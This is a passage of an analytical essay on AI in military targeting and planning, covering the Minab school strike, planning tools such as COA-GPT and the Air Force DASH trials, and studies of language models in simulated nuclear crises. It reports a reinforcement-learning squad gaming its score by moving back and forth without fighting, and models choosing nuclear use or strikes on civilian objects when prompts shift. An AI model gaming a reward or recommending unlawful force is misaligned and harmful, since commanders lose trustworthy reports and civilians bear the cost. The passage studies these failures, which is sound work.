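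Talbert also argues that the triage trap is an institutional problem and "not a software problem," because institutions decide whether to reward speed or deliberation. This is about half right, since people choose to show an officer 200 reports instead of 400 and how much time the officer gets with them. But the hotel camera dropped down the list because the model had learned too narrow a pattern of how a person looks, and a more thoughtful command culture would not have changed that.

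Three of Talbert's remedies apply only to information already on the screen. The first would have one person find a target and another authorize the strike. The second would hide the software's confidence score until an analyst had recorded a judgment. The third would require whoever approves a strike to give a one-sentence reason first. None of these would recover any of the five missing reports. Talbert recognizes this and therefore also wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations and alternative targets. However, the software can show a competing explanation only if that explanation is somewhere it can search.

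### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July there was still no final accounting and the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October, so much of what is known about the targeting comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and letters in which members of Congress summarize press reports.

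The accounts agree most closely about the data. The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and US Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to reporting summarized by Human Rights Watch (2026). The change of use was visible in satellite images, which show separate entrances appearing between mid-2015 and early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website, Air Force Times reported, citing Reuters.

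The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base next door. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's conclusion about the point of impact nonetheless fits the preliminary US inquiry. According to Just Security's summary of press accounts, that inquiry attributed the strike to a targeting error caused by outdated coding of the site.

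In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to press reports summarized in a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The analyst made the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Reviewers examined the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Three sources also told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated general alerts from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

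The analyst's note is an example of a triage trap without AI. The people choosing targets apparently could not see the note because nobody had connected two databases, not because an algorithm had discarded it. The alerts, by contrast, were visible. An alert about old intelligence is a simple way to expose a gap, since it gives a reviewer reason to look again even when nobody knows what is missing. If CNN's sources are right, people had these alerts and bypassed them. This supports Talbert on institutions, but it counts against the idea that the danger lies mainly in information that people never see.

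Lack of time is only a partial excuse. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But according to a Washington Post account relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials added hundreds of new locations to the potential target lists in those weeks, and each came with a large amount of intelligence.

AI's contribution is still in dispute. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. The Guard compound was a fixed target, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they would normally have requested a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new images,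 but it is unclear whether anyone did.

*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays an October report by Bloomberg that gave AI a larger part, citing people involved in the internal review. According to that report, military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment and not a finding of the investigation. A person who makes the final decision may still be approving a label that nobody has checked. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can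 authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough.

The March and October accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both start with people having wrong information. They disagree about whether Maven made things worse, either by moving the site up the list or by making reviewers less likely to question it. Settling this would require evidence of the site's priority before Maven recommended it, what the reviewers saw, and whether they would have checked a list compiled by colleagues more carefully. The unpublished investigation may contain the first two.

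Specialists in preventing civilian harm also did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had greatly scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress created for such work.

### Human analysts also discard most reports

Defenders of AI filtering rightly point out that human analysts also discard most of what they receive, and that this can go very badly, as it did at Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. That is plausible if someone had directed the system to look. But Bloomberg reports that the system in use took a wrong label from military records and recommended the site.

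A fair comparison would give the same stream of reports to an intelligence section working by hand, to the software alone, and to a section using the software. Researchers would need to know which reports mattered, either because they had planted them or because the operation was long over. Each of the three would produce a list of the same length in the same time, and the researchers would count the important reports missing from each list.

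They should also record *which* reports each group missed. If analysts and software each miss 10 percent of the important reports, and do so independently, both will miss only 1 percent, or on average half a report out of the 50 in the example. If both rely on the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same reports, and the second filter will add very little. This seems to have happened in the repeated reviews of the Minab site, which may all have started from the same wrong entry. That risk is one reason to trace labels back to their sources.

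The test would also need an opponent. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side lost about half its strength after decoy artillery and misleading movements drew its strikes away from the real forces. An enemy who learns what the system ranks highly can flood it with decoys or stay below its threshold. Enemies have always fooled human analysts too, so the test would have to compare how quickly each filter degrades and how soon its users can repair it.

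No public study appears to compare how often Maven and a human intelligence section miss important reports. Experiments on accepting AI advice, including the one that Kahn and colleagues ran with West Point cadets, show participants the object from the start, so they measure how people respond to a recommendation but not what a filter would keep them from seeing. Wartime records can't easily provide the comparison, because a missed report usually comes to light only after something has gone badly wrong. This is true whether or not the intelligence section uses software, so commanders have no reliable miss rate in either case.

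## How AI drafts and compares courses of action

After assessing the enemy, a military staff has to develop plans. Software can now draft those plans, test them in simulation and compare the results. It takes in the mission, some doctrine and a map, and returns a ranked list of options. Someone has chosen what a plan may contain, which enemy it has to beat and what counts as a good result. Commanders can see and change some of these choices, but others are in prompts and code that few officers will read.

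### Inside a planning system

COA-GPT is unusually well documented because Goecks and Waytowich (2024) printed the full instructions they gave its language model, a version of GPT-4. The commander supplies the mission, the terrain and the positions of both sides. The designers supplied five sentences of doctrine, which list the forms of maneuver and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. They tested the system in a modified copy of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, nine of them armored, had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

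The tightest constraint is on what a unit can do. Every unit must receive one of two commands, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to go after a particular enemy unit. It follows that command from the start of the battle until the fighting ends or someone issues a new plan. A single plan therefore can't have the tanks wait until the mortar has silenced the enemy's guns, which rules out most plans with phases or a reserve. The designers needed commands that matched functions in the game. But the commander sees only a map with arrows, a name for the plan and a short description of the strategy, none of which shows what kinds of plan the software could not have produced.

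Within those limits, the commander can change much of a plan. Goecks and Waytowich applied the same two written corrections to the plans they tested. One was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The other was to send only the scouts to the northern bridge and split the rest of the ground force between the enemy's two artillery units. The software redrew the plans to match, and average scores rose. The override worked and was fast, although both corrections happened to fit the two available commands.

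COA-GPT can offer several options, but the prompt in this test asked for a single course of action. The results therefore show how well one plan did, with and without corrections, but they show little about choosing among several. The software also simulated each plan only after a human had approved it. In a real headquarters, a commander following that sequence would approve a plan before seeing the analysis.

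Park, Shim and Kim's *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a fuller design for the South Korean military, in which courses of action are simulated before they are approved. A language model would extract the mission and its tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Other models would process maps and sensor data, and one trained on enemy doctrine would estimate the positions of unseen enemy units. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, so a commander could quickly see how much of the enemy picture was estimated.

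The system would then generate options, wargame each one against the enemy's most likely plan, and compare them on probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Because it tests against only that plan, an attack that would succeed against it but fail against a rarer, more dangerous one would still score well. A commander could ask for another simulation, but would first have to know that the original covered only one enemy plan.

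Park and colleagues don't say how much each of the three measures should count. In one passage, the system considers all of them together, while in another it selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success. Under the second rule, expected damage matters only if two plans tie. They want the interface to explain how it reached each prediction and at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage. They leave the final decision to the commander. Park and colleagues have not built or tested the whole system, so nobody knows whether officers would understand those explanations.

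The current version of COA-GPT gives commanders more control over its input. Leaders at several levels can draw their intent on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory. Researchers can also swap COA-GPT's components without rebuilding the system. This makes testing easier, but the part that generates or compares plans could change with no visible difference in the map.

### How one weight changes the winner

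Goecks and Waytowich gave a plan 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across a bridge. They used this score to compare COA-GPT with other methods, as a staff might use a score to compare options. The language model did not use it to write its plans.

Suppose a planning tool ranks two plans with the same formula. The bold plan destroys 12 enemy units and loses six of the commander's own, while the cautious plan destroys eight and loses three. Both get the same number of units across the bridges, so those points don't affect the ranking. The results are invented, but the 10-point penalty is real.

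| Plan | Enemy units destroyed | Own units lost | Score with a penalty of 10 per own unit | Score with a penalty of 15 per own unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 12 | 6 | 120 − 60 = 60 | 120 − 90 = 30 |
| Cautious | 8 | 3 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 80 − 45 = 35 |

With the original penalty, the bold plan scores 10 points higher than the cautious plan. Raising the penalty to 15 puts the cautious plan ahead by 5 points, although nothing about either plan has changed. The ranking reverses when the penalty passes about 13.3, where 120 − 6*p* equals 80 − 3*p*.

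With a penalty of 10, losing one friendly unit cancels out the gain from destroying one enemy unit. That might suit the last battle of a campaign, but a commander who has to hold the far bank for another week would probably value the surviving units more. Deciding how much loss a mission justifies is a central part of command. If an engineer sets the penalty and the commander sees only the ranking, the engineer has made that decision, even if the commander freely picks the top plan.

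This small case is easy to fix by showing the commander both results, 12 destroyed for six lost and eight destroyed for three lost. The commander can then weigh them directly and ignore the score. This stops working when the software ranks hundreds of plans and shows only five, because the weights then determine which plans the commander can compare.

The published COA-GPT results show the same problem. Without human corrections, the text-only version had a higher average total score than the earlier AI methods. It destroyed about as many enemy units as they did but lost more of its own, so its lead must have come mostly from bridge crossings. Someone who cared more about casualties than bridges might have ranked the methods differently. The best version with human feedback scored an average of 3.4 percent below a human expert, who had the advantage of being able to redirect units throughout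 the game. COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, which Goecks and Waytowich suggest may explain its heavier losses.

Weights matter even more when software learns from them. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype that generates plans by trial and error in a simulated village at Fort Irwin. A friendly squad of about ten soldiers earned 0.45 points for each enemy killed, lost 0.50 for each of its own killed, and earned 5 more for destroying the enemy squad. It also gained 0.002 points for each decision that took it closer to the enemy and lost 0.0008 for each that took it farther away.

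Corbett trained five versions of the software to attack and destroy the enemy squad. The three highest-scoring versions averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points without killing anyone. The scoring table's only other points were for getting closer, so these squads apparently earned their scores by approaching the enemy over thousands of decisions. Because a step away lost fewer points than a step forward earned, a squad could gain points by moving back and forth. Killing all ten enemies was worth 9.5 points, not much more than the best of these scores. The only version that averaged any kills, at one per run, scored 2.04.

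Corbett blames training that settled too early on a mediocre strategy, and concludes that this method alone is probably unsuitable for generating plans in the field. A leader who watched the simulated attack would see at once that it had failed, but would have no reason to suspect this from the score alone.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the most extensive public tests of AI planning tools, a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks, often within minutes. Their work is faster and narrower than a brigade's, but they also turn a commander's intent into options. Software teams had about two weeks at each event to build or adapt their tools.

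| | DASH-1 | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | July 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
| Task | Find the actions that are possible, permissible and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Build full courses of action |
| Software teams | Four companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
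| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with AI | Ten options in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
| Quality | Machine errors on par with human errors | Errors on par with humans; some options not viable | Best tool 97% viable; humans 48% |

In DASH-1, a staff worked through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with AI. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions with AI. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because the staff used the AI second. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* says the possible actions ranged from targeting to rescue and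 resupply, so the software was already helping to determine what counted as an option.

In DASH-2, software ranked the weapons that could best destroy a given target, often with reasons, and a battle manager chose from the list. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), which is based partly on watching the event, describes companies testing their tools in 45-minute simulations, often with the battle managers sitting beside the programmers. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

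Some of those solutions would have failed. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team that ran the experiment, says the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable." The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. A battle manager would have to know the weapon and remember the weather to spot that mistake.

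The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more upbeat and puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance." This is compatible with Claude's account, because human planners also make mistakes. But at the same error rate, software that generates far more plans also produces far more faulty ones. At one company, one fix to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a list of 300 options would contain about 90 faulty ones. The fix would still leave up to 30, more than anyone could carefully check in the minutes available.

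In DASH-3, the tools had to build complete courses of action, such as a long-range strike with its supporting aircraft or a plan for protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the humans' options. The Air Force evaluated the options, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Neither account identifies the judges, gives their standard for viability, or states whether they knew which options came from software. Both also omit the number of operators and the number of options behind each percentage.

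Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the comparison had other limits. The organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and given them about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. The software received the same material, but the company with the winning tool had reformatted all of it so the algorithm could read it. The 97 percent figure is also the best result from several tools, and the Air Force has not published the other results. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

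The simulation also could not fully include weather, which had caused the faulty match that Claude described after DASH-2. Organizers instead announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore not evidence that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

Even with these caveats, the large gap between 97 and 48 percent is good evidence that software can beat people at drafting plans in an unfamiliar situation with too much to read. The experiment shows much less about whether people can correct the software, because the Air Force has not reported how often operators noticed, rejected or approved faulty plans. The Air Force's questions for the experiment, reproduced by BidNet Direct, include how accurate the human-machine team's decisions were and how confident the operator was in them. Accuracy alone can't show whether the operator can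 correct the software, because a team may do well either when the software makes no mistakes or when the human catches them.

Confidence did rise. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and had increased her trust in the system. An operator who treats a draft as 80 percent finished will probably look for the other 20 percent. But operators whose own plans failed about half the time may not recognize every flaw in an AI's plan. They might still do well, since checking a plan is often easier than writing one. To find out, researchers would have to mix plans with known faults in with good ones and count how many of the faulty ones the operators stopped.

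In May 2026 the Air Force chained three of these functions. One company's tool identified what was happening, another matched forces to it and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes an air battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six. A chain can also carry a mistake forward. If the first tool fails to recognize a ship, the next can't match a weapon to it, and the final list will look complete even though it has no plan for the ship. The Air Force ran another DASH later in 2026, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for viability.

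### Staff college and field trials

Army trials have been smaller but show more of what officers did when they disagreed with the software. On November 12, 2025, 32 officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College used an AI agent to wargame plans they had spent three days developing themselves for a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. In each turn, the officers entered their moves, the agent judged the results, and the officers checked its answer before going on. They finished nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*.

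The officers overruled the agent repeatedly. When it underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, they made the enemy more lethal. They also stopped it from moving supply units that nobody had ordered to move. The agent, in turn, caught a fuel shortage at a forward base that the logistics team had missed. The wargame provides some of the best public evidence that officers will correct a planning tool, although, as at Fort Polk, nobody counted the errors that officers missed. The instructors and students who wrote the account also took part in the wargame, and *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes it as their own creation.

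The college's officers also compared plans with weighted scores. One plan received 8 out of 10 for tempo, which is how fast a force decides and acts relative to its opponent, and 7 out of 10 for sustainability. The article doesn't give the weights. A commander who sees the separate scores, and not just a total, can apply different weights.

Another exercise at the college found that the amount of detail in a prompt influenced the results. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes how the officers gave an AI agent a detailed list of friendly actions for their first course of action. The outcomes consistently favored their own side, and they had to step in often. For the second course of action, they ran two agents side by side, one with a detailed prompt and one with a short prompt that covered only the main effort and key tasks. They considered the results from the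 short prompt far more realistic. A staff that tested one plan with a detailed prompt and another with a short one could end up preferring the first because its prompt was more detailed.

In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The agent predicted that the friendly force would keep 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy's would fall to 40 percent. The officers thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The agent had assumed that aircraft and artillery were fully available, while the officers had unconsciously assumed that both would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weak air support and artillery, friendly combat power fell to 55 percent.

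This shows only that the prediction changed in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, though the officers took it as proof that the agent's original logic was sound. Whether 75 percent was right depends on how well the artillery would have performed in a real battle. For a commander, though, the number matters less than the officers' method, which was to find an assumption they could understand, change it and see how much the answer depended on it.

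At Fort Polk, the brigade kept AI out of this step, and the plans officer built the courses of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. In the Modern War Institute account, the captains want brigades to write this limit into their standing procedures before they are under the pressure of an operation. The exercise shows that a staff can use AI for other work and still draw up its own options. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI would have drawn up better ones.

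### When a longer list widens the choice

Supporters of these tools argue that they give commanders more choice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the aim was to have computers consider every possible effect across air, space and cyber, and then give commanders "the highest quality menu of decisions." A human staff in a hurry may produce three options, all familiar. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane when he needed to investigate something. The exercise made him consider a satellite, which would not put a crew in danger.

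More options also make it less risky to reject a plan. Suppose a tool produces 100 plans, of which 97 are viable, as with the best tool in DASH-3, and an operator rejects the three faulty ones and seven good ones. If the operator replaces those ten with handmade plans that work 48 percent of the time, about 95 of the 100 plans will be viable, slightly fewer than if the operator had rejected nothing. If the replacements come from the tool and are as good as its other plans, almost all 100 will be viable, so the same rejections improve the result.

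That benefit depends on the alternatives having different faults. If a tool ignores clouds in one plan, it may ignore them in the next. A large number of options can also hide a lack of variety, since 300 routes over one bridge are all useless if the enemy destroys it. The 2024 version of COA-GPT could use only two commands in its plans, however many plans a commander asked for. A language model that favored escalation in a crisis could likewise bias every option on the list toward it.

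Unfamiliar options are also harder to judge. Mucheberger said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The satellite was valuable to him because he would not have thought of it, but his unfamiliarity also made it harder to tell whether the software had chosen the right one. A headquarters could ask a space officer to check that option, though this would use up some of the time the software had saved.

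So the supporters are right when the software adds to what the staff would have drawn up, the options differ in ways that matter to the mission, and the commander can change the limits and see the predicted results behind the ranking. The critics are right when the software's list replaces the staff's own and the commander sees only a few high-ranked plans chosen with weights someone else set. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund described something close to what the critics fear. With a human on the loop, as Ohlund uses the term, the computer makes all the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the human then makes "some final decisions."

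A staff that sees the software's draft before sketching its own may stay close to that draft even when it has reason to abandon it. Corbett proposes instead giving the software the leader's own plan as a starting example and letting it search for improvements. Corbett's main reason is to speed up training, and the approach is still untested. But a leader who had drawn up the original plan could compare the two versions to see what the software had changed.

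## How language models behave in simulated crises

Rejecting the top plan on a list and choosing another helps a commander only if the plans have different faults. Suppose a tool drafts five plans, each with a one-in-five chance of using more force than the mission needs. If those chances are independent, all five plans will be too forceful in about one list in 3,000. If the excess comes from the model that drafted them, all five could be too forceful in one list in five. In that case, a commander who rejects the first plan and takes the fourth has overridden the software but still has a plan that uses too much force.

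Researchers have tested whether language models consistently favor one sort of advice, mainly by having them play out international crises. Most have studied escalation to more dangerous forms of conflict, often including the use of nuclear weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran the best known of these experiments, says that no one is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos." He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

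### The 2024 experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, Juan-Pablo Rivera and four others, 2024) tested five models as the leaders of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as finding that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now obsolete, but few later experiments have included a human comparison.

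### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game.

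In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets. The count includes every action numbered 450 or above, but two of those, 850 and 950, are threats rather than strikes, so some of these games may have involved no nuclear strike. The simulation also replaced some nuclear-level choices with more extreme ones to represent accidents. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

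The options that models avoid may matter more to a commander than the ones they choose. Eight of the 30 options in the simulation were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them on any turn, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. A planning tool with the same gap would never list a concession as an option.

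GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In the six games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level once and lost all four games against other models. It reached that level in all eight games with a deadline and won six. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### Models as advisers

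In two other studies from 2026, researchers asked models for advice, which is closer to staff work than playing a president. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and had eight models recommend one of a fixed set of options to a named country. In about half of the scenarios, the choice was how far to escalate a crisis. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the threat. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

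On the escalation prompts, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended a strike less than 2 percent of the time. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks once would see only one of those answers and might assume the model gives it consistently.

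The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added sentences did. Across all eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be accurate, because countries do have different nuclear doctrines. Even so, the same model could give an American staff restrained advice about its own options and play the enemy much more aggressively in a wargame. Without experts' answers to the same questions, the staff couldn't tell whether the model was exaggerating the enemy's aggression.

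Touchent (2026) varied the language of the prompt in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models each received a fixed history of nine rounds and advised a nation called Alpha on the tenth and final round. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt told the model that Alpha's leaders expected it to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and strategic position 30 times.

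When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Japanese made little difference when launching was Alpha's only way to win. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Changing the language could also raise the launch rate. With Alpha far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of runs in English, 13 percent in Japanese, and 100 percent in both French and Portuguese.

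In a follow-up, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent when told to reason in English. With the same English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, it had launched in only 40 percent of runs, so one sentence telling it to write its analysis in English more than doubled the rate. A staff officer could add a sentence like that to a standard prompt without intending to change the advice.

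GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies, with very different results.

| Experiment | Role of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | National leader | 1 game in 6 |
| Payne, with a deadline | National leader | 8 games in 8 |
| Touchent | Adviser, with a risk-free launch available | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a named country | Under 2% of answers |

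Part of the gap comes from how Payne counts. A model can escalate on every turn of a game, while the advisers answered each question once. But a model with an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in only about a fifth of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of the games with a deadline. Most of the gap must therefore come from the set-up, unless the model's settings differed greatly between the studies. A claim about whether GPT-5.2 is "escalatory" means little without a description of the test.

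### Civilian targets

Many headquarters choose targets, though most will never plan a nuclear strike. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 choosing actions for the nations involved. All three models chose to strike civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

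Drinkall also scored strikes by the civilian deaths they could be expected to cause. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who approved each turn's strikes by comparing them with the previous turn's might not notice the gradual rise. The models also differed, so an official who picks one for a planning tool is also choosing how much legal and moral risk its drafts will carry. Drinkall tested publicly available models and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

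### Turning escalation down

If a few words can make a model more aggressive, they might also restrain one. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this with the wargame that Schneider's team had used. Eight nations, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran each version of the game ten times.

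One change lowered the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against the risk of a hostile response | 4.61 | 28% |
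| Prompt to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, because users without technical training can make these changes at no cost.

These results show that escalation isn't a fixed property of a model. However, the researchers didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a lower escalation score may mean better advice or just more timid advice. Even with the most effective changes, the nations became more aggressive over the 14 days. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent but could give a commander less varied options. If 50 words in the prompt can cut the score by more than half, other wording could presumably raise it, so whoever writes the prompt has some control over how forceful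 the plans are.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows what causes AI escalation. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

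League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives, not the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say this can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, with no assigned goals and no menu of moves.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. League and Dawson quote them as saying that models learn from text full of coercion and deterrence theory, with relatively little reasoning about de-escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider's team suspects the same cause, although Schneider told Politico, according to The Decoder, "We don't really know why that is." Touchent's results give the idea some support. When Claude Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs the prompt had not mentioned, perhaps because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons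 dwells on their victims.

Later training matters too. Of the five models in the 2024 wargame, the one that escalated most was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones. Payne's games also provide evidence that models differ under the same conditions. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Claude and Gemini, playing the same scenario under identical rules, reached threats against cities within 16 turns.

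The wording of the scenarios is one cause, and readers can check it because Payne published the prompts. The scenario about allies includes a warning that backing down will look like weakness. Another includes the claims that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action." A human staff officer who received that briefing might also recommend a strike. Jensen and colleagues added milder sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike, which raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for three of the eight models.

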